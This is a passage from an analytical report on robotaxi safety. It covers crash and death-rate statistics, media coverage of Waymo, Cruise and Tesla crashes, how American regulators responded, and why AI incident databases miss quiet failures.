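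Jang's results are less certain than the IIHS ones. The paper is a single-author preprint that relies on a language model to sort crashes by type, and the model was right in 74% of the cases Jang could check. For single-vehicle crashes, the sorting errors probably make the difference look smaller than it is. For turning crashes, Jang had no data to check the sorting against. The human data end in 2024, so the comparison leaves out about two-thirds of the automated-vehicle crashes Jang collected, which happened later. The study was open to every operator, but Waymo accounted for at least 79% of the driverless crashes, so the results are mostly about Waymo.

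Robotaxis are often empty, which also complicates injury comparisons. About half of the driverless crashes in the federal data involved a vehicle with no passenger. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes he compared injured someone, against 66% of the crashes with human drivers. When the robotaxi had someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap. Empty vehicles do mean fewer injuries, but that part of the gap isn't evidence that robotaxis drive better.

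Counting tow-aways, by contrast, makes robotaxi crashes look more serious than they are, because operators often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if it is barely scratched. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

### Why death rates remain uncertain

Automated vehicles haven't driven enough miles to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2016 and roughly 40,000 people died on the roads, or one death for every 80 million miles, according to Recode's *Elon Musk says Tesla crashes shouldn't be front page news* (2018). At that rate, we would expect about four deaths in the roughly 300 million miles that automated vehicles had driven by the end of 2025, or about two if the vehicles were twice as safe. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as the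 average driver would still have a 28% chance of two deaths or fewer.

If a fleet drove n miles without a death, the highest death rate compatible with that record would be about 3/n per mile. To show that its death rate is below one per 80 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 240 million miles with no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 380 million. Showing a large improvement takes far more driving. Recode cited a University of Michigan estimate that it would take 11 billion miles to be 80% confident that self-driving cars are 90% safer than human drivers.

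The average is also the wrong benchmark because it includes motorcyclists, drunk drivers and fast rural roads, while robotaxis work mostly in cities. Deaths in robotaxi crashes include those that somebody else caused, for example by speeding into the back of a stationary robotaxi. A fair comparison would need a death rate for ordinary drivers on the same streets, but that rate is uncertain too because deaths there are rare.

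The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers is fairly strong, but the evidence on deaths is weak. Fatal crashes matter most and the least is known about them, which is a legitimate reason to look closely at each serious crash.

### How much coverage the crashes get

Most crashes of automated vehicles seem to get little coverage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. Jang counted 828 separate crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Even if all 75 incidents had happened in those four years, the database would include fewer than one crash in ten. Volunteers submit most of its articles and no doubt miss many local stories, so the share of crashes that some newspaper mentioned must be higher. Still,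 a few crashes seem to get nearly all of the lasting attention.

The 75 automated-vehicle incidents in the database had 565 press reports, or about 7.5 each. That is about twice the average for incidents involving deepfakes (fake but realistic images, audio or video), which had 1,114 reports across 296 incidents, or about 3.8 each.

That is about the closest the published figures come to a direct comparison of attention to physical and digital failures, but it is crude. Both groups contain only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote about, so quiet failures are missing. A handful of deaths may also have raised the average considerably. The figure also doesn't measure harm, since some deepfake frauds cost a great deal of money and many of the vehicle incidents may have been minor.

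The press record is a poor guide to the number of crashes. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days, and Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database month by month from January 2019. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. Allowing for the delay before stories appear raised it to 0.20 at most, which could still be due to chance.

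Press coverage did increase after deaths. The number of incidents recorded in the database rose sharply after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and again in 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Each time, it returned to its usual level within six to twelve months.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of incidents in the database by the miles that autonomous vehicles drove in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while mileage grew, so incidents per mile gradually fell. They attributed the incidents people were seeing to growing fleets rather than worsening safety.

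The downward trend is weak evidence, however. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least that steep about 27% of the time. The incidents also come from press reports, so even a real fall in the ratio could mean either that the cars had become safer or that news outlets had become less likely to cover minor crashes. Distinguishing between these explanations would require tracking the share of officially reported crashes that make the news each year.

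A content analysis of 359 articles about autonomous driving, published in five German newspapers and news sites from May 2017 to October 2018, found that about three-quarters were neutral in tone. More articles mentioned opportunities (59%) than risks (35%), so the coverage as a whole was mildly optimistic. In the two weeks after a crash, the tone became more negative, especially in headlines, but the balance of arguments inside the articles stayed the same. 42% of the articles did not mention how automated the vehicle was, so readers could easily have mistaken a driver-assistance crash for a failure of a driverless car. These articles were published before robotaxis were common in any city, so the findings may not describe coverage now.

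In an experiment published in 2018, Anania and colleagues found that people who had read negative headlines about driverless vehicles were less willing to ride in one than people who had read positive headlines. The experiment measured reactions to headlines people had just read, so it doesn't show whether a burst of stories after a real crash changes opinions for long.

*What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes?* (King, 2023) found that about 30% of local news accounts of fatal Tesla crashes mentioned fire. In a separate collection of 71 Tesla deaths, King's team found fires in 26% of cases, compared with 3.3% of fatal crashes of conventional vehicles. If those figures are right, reporters mentioned fire often because fires were common in these crashes, rather than to sensationalize them.

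Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the coverage of robotaxi crashes with that of equally severe crashes by human drivers. Without that comparison, the claim that robotaxi crashes get disproportionate coverage is plausible but unproven. A study would have to match crashes by severity and city, and measure coverage per crash separately from total coverage. For example, if a city's newspapers covered 10 of its 100 robotaxi crashes and 400 of its 20,000 human-driver crashes, they would cover 40 times as many human-driver crashes, but each robotaxi crash would be five times as likely to be covered.

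### Musk's complaint and the journalists' reply

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the best-known complaint about this coverage. In May 2018 a Tesla Model S ran into a fire truck at about 60 mph, and the driver broke her ankle. She said she had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and looking at her phone. After the Washington Post covered the crash, Musk tweeted that it was "super messed up" for a broken ankle to make the front page when some 40,000 American road deaths in a year got "almost no coverage". Ross Gerber, an investor, added that 109 people had died on the roads that day and that no reporter had covered any of them.

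The driver was supposed to be watching the road, so the crash did not involve a robotaxi. But people make the same argument about robotaxis, and the same replies apply.

Musk's factual claim was exaggerated. Jalopnik's *The Problem Isn't Media Coverage Of Semi-Autonomous Car Crashes* pointed out that local television news regularly covers serious crashes. Musk could more fairly have said that individual crashes rarely make national news and that few outlets report on the yearly total. That is a reasonable complaint about coverage of road deaths in general, and it doesn't depend on Tesla.

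Jalopnik replied mainly that the technology made the crash news. It agreed that not every Tesla crash deserved a story, but said this one did because the driver had apparently trusted a system that required her attention, similar crashes kept happening, and carmakers were selling such systems as safe before proving that they were. Recode made a similar argument. It said that Musk himself accepted that Autopilot was still unproven, and that when a company tests a product on the public, counting its accidents is one way for the public to follow the test.

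Musk said there was one death for every 320 million miles in cars equipped with Autopilot, about four times better than the national average. Recode questioned the comparison. It was unclear whether Autopilot had been on for all of those miles, and drivers use it mainly on highways, while the national figure covers every kind of road. The national figure also includes the deaths of motorcyclists and cyclists, while Tesla's included only the deaths of drivers and pedestrians that the company knew about. These doubts gave reporters reason to treat Autopilot's safety as an open question.

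The journalists' reply resembles Slovic's point about Three Mile Island, that an accident can matter as evidence even if it does little harm. When a car hits a fire truck with an automated system engaged, people may learn something about every car with the same software, whereas a crash caused by a driver looking at her phone is evidence about one driver.

But the argument gets weaker as robotaxis drive more. In 2018 they had driven so little that almost any crash was informative. After some 300 million miles and well over two thousand reported crashes, another minor crash adds almost nothing to what people know about how safe robotaxis are, so putting it on the front page needs a different justification. A death is still informative because there have been so few, and so is a new kind of failure, or an old one that recurs after the company has said it is fixed.

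## What do robotaxi regulators act on, and is the response excessive?

Some of the strongest actions against robotaxis followed behaviour that hurt nobody. The table lists the main American cases since 2023. In most of these cases, a "recall" is a software update that Waymo sends to its own cars, and a "recall query" is an NHTSA investigation into whether an earlier recall worked.

| Event | Injuries | Response | Time from event to response |
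|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian in San Francisco, October 2, 2023 | One, serious | California DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | 22 days |
| Waymo car drives around a school bus in Atlanta, September 22, 2025 | None | NHTSA opens an investigation; Waymo recalls 3,067 vehicles | 25 days; 79 days |
| Waymo cars keep passing school buses after a software fix, from November 2025 | None reported | NHTSA opens a recall query on 2,895 vehicles | About a year |
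| Waymo car hits a child in Santa Monica, January 23, 2026 | One, minor | NHTSA opens an investigation | 5 days |
| Waymo cars enter freeway construction zones 13 times, April 11 to May 18, 2026 | None reported | Waymo restricts freeway driving; it then decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles | 1 day and 21 days after the last entries |
| Waymo car loses sight of a police officer directing traffic, moves off and collides with another vehicle, May 8, 2026 | Not stated | Waymo recalls 4,488 vehicles | 195 days |
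| Tesla launches its Cybercab, September 3, 2026 | None | NHTSA opens an audit of the car's safety certification | 1 day |
| Waymo cars enter a closed construction zone, and another tries to pass a police roadblock, November 5 and 6, 2026 | None | California DMV bans Waymo from the state's freeways | 5 days after the second event |

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, is the only company in the table that lost its permits, and the crash was only part of the reason. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

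Cruise met the California DMV the next day and did not mention the dragging. The department said it saw video only up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency about ten days later. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that poor internet connections had interfered with Cruise's attempts to play the video to regulators, and that its staff had relied on the video to show what happened.

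The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because it considered the cars unsafe and because it said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

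Regulators have good reason to punish concealment more than crashes, because they rely on accounts that the companies write themselves. This helps justify a suspension that looks harsh for one crash that a human driver started. Suppose an honest report costs a company $1 million in repairs and lost business, and a company that hides the facts has a one in five chance of being caught. The penalty for hiding them must then be more than $5 million, or concealment will be cheaper on average.

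### School buses

A news report about a single car started the school bus case. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries. The car approached the bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to where students were getting off.

Attention to the conspicuous Atlanta incident helped uncover quieter ones, because it led the Austin school district to review footage from its own bus cameras. The district found that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 20 times since August 2025 and that its bus drivers had not reported any of these violations, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

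In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would move off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software on November 17 and said it believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. But according to Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had made the changes. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the school day until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

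NHTSA demanded more details but did not announce its recall query until November 9, 2026. The Austin district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Reuters' *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), published in Claims Journal. Austin totals range from 19 to 25 depending on the source and date. A year is a long time to wait before formally investigating whether a fix for a danger to children has worked, so regulators did not overreact in this case.

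### Freeways

Waymo's first freeway problem was cars driving into roadworks. On April 11 and 19, 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. The software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

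Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, before any regulator ordered it to. It changed the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when the car might be in one, and improved its information about planned closures. It resumed freeway driving from June 25.

The problem recurred in eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and in three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries, according to Waymo's recall papers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). When the California DMV imposed its ban on November 11, it cited two events: on November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and on November 6, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Video of the second event had spread widely on social media (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides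 on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the day of the ban. On November 19 it filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over officers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the end of November it still had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem, so it was keeping its cars off freeways.

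### What sets off a strong response

Regulators do not respond to crashes alone. The freeway ban followed two events in which cars drove through cones and nobody was injured. The child's injury in Santa Monica drew a faster investigation, but nobody restricted the fleet.

Repetition seems to matter more. According to CBS News, the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. NHTSA opened its recall query on school buses for the same reason. When a problem returns after a company says it has solved it, regulators learn something about how well the company finds and corrects faults in general.

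Regulators can also act more easily when someone has recorded the behaviour and it is clear who is responsible. Waymo owns the cars, operates them and controls the software, so a regulator knows which company to give orders to and what to tell it to change.

In the collision involving the police officer, the car had stopped as the officer directed. Then cross-traffic blocked its view of him, the junction seemed clear, and the car moved off into another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the filing, dates the collision to May 8 and adds that Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September. If the date is right, the recall came more than six months after an actual collision, while a ban came within a week of the events on the freeway. The collision seems to have been a single event with little publicity. It may also have taken more thought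 to address, since Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should respond to hand signals.

Regulators also act when nothing has happened on the road. A day after Tesla launched the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, NHTSA began examining how the company had certified about 1,000 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). The dispute was over whether Tesla had wrongly assumed that some federal standards did not apply. NHTSA does not seem generally hostile to robotaxis. It had just given Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption to charge for rides in a similar vehicle, and was rewriting its standards to remove what it called unnecessary barriers.

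The table cannot show how much publicity affects regulators, because it includes only cases in which somebody acted. The November freeway events were both repeated and widely seen, so either the repetition or the publicity could explain the DMV's speed. To separate the two, a researcher would need a list of everything regulators knew about, including the repeated faults that never made the news and drew no response.

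### Six vehicles and one bus

The near miss in Austin on January 12, 2026, allows a direct comparison with human drivers. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in the opposite direction. After those four vehicles had passed, a remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the bus's signals. The Waymo car drove on, and the vehicle behind it followed.

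Six vehicles broke the law, but only the one that had stopped became the subject of a federal investigation. Whether this shows bias depends partly on what happened to the other five.

The bus had cameras to photograph vehicles that passed it. In Austin, passing a bus with such cameras is a civil offence with a $300 fine, according to Austin ISD, the school district. The district's police review the footage and mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The other five owners were therefore probably liable for a $300 fine each, but NTSB's account does not mention whether they were fined.

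Police have also cited Waymo for violations reported by the Austin and Atlanta districts, according to Education Week (2026). But 24 fines of $300 come to $7,200, which is unlikely to change how a large company designs its software. The federal investigation can influence design decisions that fines cannot.

Still, human drivers commit by far the most violations. When Waymo had 24 violations in Austin, the district had issued more than 7,000 in total, about 300 for each one by Waymo. Nationwide, drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to state transport directors' figures cited by Education Week. Five human drivers passing one bus within moments also suggests that the road layout, or drivers' knowledge of the law, is worth investigating.

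A fair comparison would adjust for how much Waymo's cars drive. According to an opinion column in School Transportation News, just over 100 Waymo cars committed 25 violations, or one for every four cars, compared with one for every 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin. By the column's estimate, Waymo's rate was about 65 times as high.

That figure is too high because robotaxis spend much more time on the road. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it estimated that Waymo had about 2,000 cars driving two million miles a week, or about 52,000 miles per car per year. If an ordinary car covers 12,000 miles a year, the ratio per mile falls from 65 to about 15. Robotaxis also stay in the city, where the district's buses run, while many of the 2.1 million ordinary vehicles belong to people in the suburbs. The best denominator would be the number of times each kind of vehicle met a stopped bus,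 but nobody seems to have counted this. Waymo's rate was probably worse than the average driver's, but how much worse is unclear.

The column also noted that only 1% of ticketed drivers offend again, while Waymo repeated its mistake 24 times. This comparison treats the fleet as one driver, although the calculation of its violation rate treated it as a hundred drivers. The low repeat rate also does not show that the fines work. Only one vehicle in 263 got a ticket, so few drivers would get a second one even if they kept offending.

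### One fault in every car

The best argument for treating robotaxis more strictly than individual drivers is that all the cars share their software. Suppose Waymo's software has a fault that causes one dangerous manoeuvre every million miles. The fleet drove about 14 million miles a month between July 2025 and February 2026, so at that pace the fault would cause about 170 dangerous manoeuvres a year. A human driver with the same fault, driving 12,000 miles a year, would make the mistake about once in 83 years. Correcting the software would therefore prevent about 170 dangerous manoeuvres a year, while retraining the driver would prevent almost none.

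Robotaxis that share software can also fail at the same time. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of robotaxis stood still at junctions because traffic lights across the city had gone dark, as Thubron described in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. This is more serious than the nuisance of one stalled car because dozens at once could block an ambulance.

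But every car also shares whatever the software does well, so if it is better than most people at yielding to pedestrians, the whole fleet is. The shared-defect argument is therefore a good reason to work hard to find and fix faults, but a weaker reason to take the cars off the road in the meantime.

Another argument is that pedestrians and road workers never agreed to take part in a trial of driverless cars. They never agreed to be near tired or drunk drivers either, so the argument has limited force if robotaxis make them safer. But average risk can fall while the risk to particular people rises. A robotaxi that rarely hits other cars but sometimes drives into roadworks could make passengers safer and road workers less safe. The workers would have a legitimate complaint even if total injuries fell. The DMV specifically mentioned road workers when it called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent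 hazard.

### How much can a clean record prove?

Regulators might also be strict because they do not yet know how dangerous the cars are. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate is about 3/n per mile.

Suppose deaths happen independently at a true rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, or very nearly 3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, there would be more than a 95% chance of at least one death. A record of n miles without a death therefore rules out rates above 3/n, called the zero-event bound, with 95% confidence.

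In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the rule of three to driverless cars. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

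Waymo now drives that far in under two years. It passed 200 million miles in February 2026, and at its earlier pace of 14 million miles a month, it would have reached about 330 million in November. The actual total is probably higher, since the fleet has grown. If there had been no deaths over 330 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 0.9 per 100 million miles, and Waymo would have passed Kalra and Paddock's test.

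But it has not had a completely clean record. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Each death in the record raises the bound:

| Deaths in the record | Highest rate compatible with 330 million miles (per 100 million) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
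| 0 | 0.9 | 275 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 435 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 578 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 711 |

The national rate includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers was blameless. Anyone who thinks it unfair to count a death that a stationary Waymo robotaxi did nothing to cause should therefore exclude such deaths for human drivers too.

The total mileage is also weak evidence about safety in new conditions. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only in November 2025, and the sources behind these cases don't give its freeway mileage. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week. If one trip in 20 includes ten miles of freeway, it would drive about a million freeway miles a month, or perhaps ten million in total after allowing for the pause. Ten million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the national average.

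The same reasoning applies to near misses. Waymo reported 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November with no collisions. For such a small number, 3/n is slightly too high. The exact upper bound is 24%, the probability p for which (1 − p)^11 equals 5%. The record is therefore compatible with up to about a one in four chance of a collision each time a car enters a closed lane. The real uncertainty is greater, because cars that enter the same construction zone on the same night are not independent tests.

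Another reason for more caution on freeways is that remote assistants may respond too slowly when a robotaxi needs help. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, made this point in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). A car at a stopped school bus can wait for an answer from an assistant in Michigan, but a car going 70 mph travels about 100 feet every second.

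### What a ban costs

An investigation mostly takes staff time, while a ban changes how people travel. If robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers, sending passengers back to human drivers will cause some injuries. Nobody will connect these injuries with the ban, because the crashes will look ordinary.

Robotaxis look like a small concern when judged by total crashes. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 vehicle crashes in 2024, and federal records show fewer than two dozen involving an autonomous vehicle in Austin that year, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers). This is the company's own figure, and it may not hold on freeways because most of Waymo's driving has been on ordinary streets.

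The comparison can be difficult even for a single event, such as the Santa Monica collision. Thubron reports that Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the girl. Waymo also said that, according to a peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the model is right, a human driver would probably have injured her more severely.

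But the model only compares reactions after the child appeared. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been more cautious before then, since it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. A careful parent might have been driving at 10 mph. The investigation was reasonable even if Waymo's figures are correct, because braking fast doesn't show that the car was cautious enough beforehand.

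For the freeway ban, we can estimate what would have to be true for it to prevent more injuries than it causes. The following assumptions are rough:

- The ban and Waymo's suspension elsewhere move a million freeway miles a month to human drivers.
- Human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on these trips.
- Apart from its problem with closed lanes, Waymo has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as its researchers found for ordinary streets in 2024.
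- Without the ban, Waymo cars would enter closed lanes eight times a month, the rate between October 1 and November 9.

Human drivers would have one injury crash a month on these trips and Waymo would have 0.2, so the ban adds 0.8 injury crashes a month. It also prevents eight entries into closed lanes a month. If each entry has a 10% chance of injuring someone, the ban prevents as many injury crashes as it causes. If the chance is lower, the ban causes more than it prevents.

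The break-even chance falls to 5% if Waymo's advantage on freeways is only half as large as assumed, and further if some passengers stay in Waymo cars and take slower streets, or don't travel at all. But many passengers would probably switch to Uber or Lyft, because without freeways Waymo's routes, journey times and prices could compare less well, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*.

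Severity matters even more. Most injury crashes are minor, but a car that hits a road worker at freeway speed will probably kill them. If we count that as 20 times as bad as an ordinary injury crash, the ban is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a collision is above 0.5% per entry. Eleven entries without a collision are consistent with a true chance of either 0.1% or 10%, so we cannot judge from the injury record whether the ban was excessive.

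The DMV could have chosen a less drastic measure than a ban, such as requiring Waymo to avoid planned roadworks or drive more slowly. But Waymo had already tried using better information about closures and software that slowed its cars near construction, and the cars still drove into closed lanes. That makes the ban easier to defend in November than it would have been in May.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, supported the ban. He called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and said that was good because the incidents were concerning (quoted in WFTV, 2026). He also said Waymo needs freeways to serve airports, which account for much of the value of its business. The ban therefore gives the company a far stronger reason to fix the problem than a traffic fine would.

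Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said autonomous vehicles are still safer than human drivers, according to the data, but often fail to understand context. He saw the ban as a chance to improve the technology. WFTV describes both men as applauding the decision, though Riggs's remarks are just as consistent with support for a narrower restriction. Their views are compatible, since a car can be safer than a human driver on average and still be bad at recognising a closed lane.

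The ban does more harm the longer it lasts. The DMV says it will lift the restriction when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work, and the zero-event bound gives a rough estimate of how much driving that might take. On the assumptions above, Waymo cars were entering closed lanes about eight times per million freeway miles. To show with 95% confidence that a new fix had cut this rate by 90%, to 0.8 per million, Waymo would have to drive about 3.75 million freeway miles without entering a closed lane. That would take nearly four months at the old pace, and longer in tests with a person behind the wheel, which would probably use fewer cars. Simulations and staged closures on a test track could shorten the wait if regulators trusted them.

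## Why do some AI failures never enter the public record?

The California DMV could act on Waymo's closed-lane incidents because it knew about them. Regulators and researchers never hear of many other AI failures. Their main public sources are AI incident databases, which volunteers or software compile mostly from the news. A failure must pass several stages to appear in one, and a failure that raised no alarm can be missed at any of them.

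### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a failure must pass through to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The Santa Monica collision passed all six easily, but the hypothetical billing error could fail at every one.

Detection means someone can notice the harm. People noticed the collision at once, but the billing error went unseen for eleven months.

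The next filter is attribution, which means recognising the harm as an AI failure. The car had no driver, so everyone knew an automated system was involved, whoever was at fault. An auditor who finds the overcharge sees only a wrong tariff, which an agent, a clerk or an outdated price list could have caused. Because customers get a refund whatever the cause, the company may never find out which it was.

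Someone must also record the harm, and the record must survive. Waymo's car carried sensors, and federal rules required a crash report. The utility will keep its bills, but it may have deleted the log of the agent's steps, which could be the only evidence of why the agent chose that tariff. Even a surviving record is of little use until someone looks at it, as with the footage of Waymo cars from cameras on Austin's school buses.

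Disclosure means the record reaches someone who reports it. Waymo had to tell the government about the collision. A utility that discovers an overcharge would probably prefer to refund its customers quietly, and it may have no duty to mention AI.

Someone must then add the report to a database. News outlets covered the collision, so anyone compiling incidents could find it. But a volunteer who looks for incidents in technology news would probably miss a notice about refunds in a utility regulator's files.

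The last filter is the database's definition of an incident, which the report has to fit. A car hitting a child fits any of the usual definitions. The billing error is 88,000 small overcharges, and if the only article about it blames "a computer error", an editor has no reason to include it.

Many failures fall between these two cases. Mengesha and colleagues give algorithmic bias a moderate chance of inclusion when victims challenge it in court, because the harm leaves evidence but may be hard to attribute. A gradual harm can therefore enter the record if someone has the money and patience to sue.

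### Why the losses multiply

Each filter acts only on failures that passed the earlier ones, so the share that reaches the database is the product of the pass rates. The rates below are invented and cover five filters, leaving out the database's definition, which every failure is assumed to fit.

| Filter | Pass rate, robotaxi crash | Pass rate, quiet agent error | Errors left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
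| Detection | 0.95 | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| Attribution | 0.95 | 0.3 | 900 |
| Recording | 0.95 | 0.5 | 450 |
| Disclosure | 0.95 | 0.2 | 90 |
| Capture | 0.95 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Share reaching the database | 77% | 0.45% | |

If there were 10,000 failures of each kind, the database would contain about 7,700 crashes and 45 agent errors. That is about 170 crashes for every error, even though each filter lets crashes through at less than five times the rate of agent errors.

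This also means that fixing one filter does less than we might expect. If companies detected 95% of their agents' errors instead of 30%, and nothing else changed, about 140 of the 10,000 errors would reach the database, where crashes would still outnumber them 54 to one.

The multiplication is correct only if each rate applies to the failures that passed the earlier filters. Multiplying overall averages could exaggerate the losses, because the errors that are easiest to detect are probably also the easiest to attribute and report. In the extreme case, every error that passed the strictest filter would also pass the others. Then 20% of errors would reach the database, and crashes would outnumber them by less than five to one.

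The 77% figure is also much too high for an ordinary robotaxi crash. The AI Incident Database contains fewer than one in ten of the crashes that companies reported to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. If 9% of crashes and 0.45% of agent errors entered the database, the rate for crashes would be 20 times the rate for agent errors. The 77% figure is more plausible for crashes that kill someone or prompt an investigation.

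But most of the missing crashes are public elsewhere. California publishes its own crash reports, separate from the federal ones, and Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 970 of them, dated from October 2014 to March 2026, in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*. The reports are hard to analyse in bulk because they mix form fields, marked diagrams and free text, but researchers can obtain them. Nobody has to file equivalent reports for ordinary errors by AI agents.

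We can't work out the number of quiet failures from the databases, because small mistakes about the filters multiply. With the invented rates, 45 recorded agent errors imply 10,000 actual ones. If each of the five rates were 1.5 times as high, the same 45 would imply only about 1,300.

### How the databases collect incidents

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, usually by sending a news article, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, the database had received 5,866 submissions and contained 1,460 incidents. A group of 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to read, although some search for incidents or set up keyword alerts.

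A few people therefore have a lot of influence over what enters the database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents as of May 2024. The Guardian was the most common source of articles. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. The paper warned that the number of police cases might partly reflect the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of them.

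The editors also have to judge incidents on thin evidence. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says that some uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm is unavoidable, and that some patterns of incidents are inherently difficult to file.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, because it relies on software instead of volunteers. A news service supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The system processes four days of news at a time, so it may count an article published a week after the first as a second incident. It also tends to include articles that discuss a problem generally without describing a particular incident.

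Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The estimate of about 4 million harmful or inadequate chatbot conversations in 2025 came from usage figures, since no database could have supplied it. Someone who looked only at the monitor would see three cases and not know that millions of conversations had gone wrong. The two numbers measure different things, because most of those conversations probably did not lead to a known injury.

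Official attention can also help get an event into the monitor. The monitor lists crashes of Avride robotaxis in Texas that caused property damage and a minor injury. The machine-written explanation in OECD's *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* (2026) cites NHTSA's investigation as confirmation that the AI system was involved in the harm. This is weak reasoning, because an investigation normally means only that a regulator suspects a problem. If the monitor's software often treats investigations as confirmation, failures that regulators already investigate will pass the attribution filter more easily.

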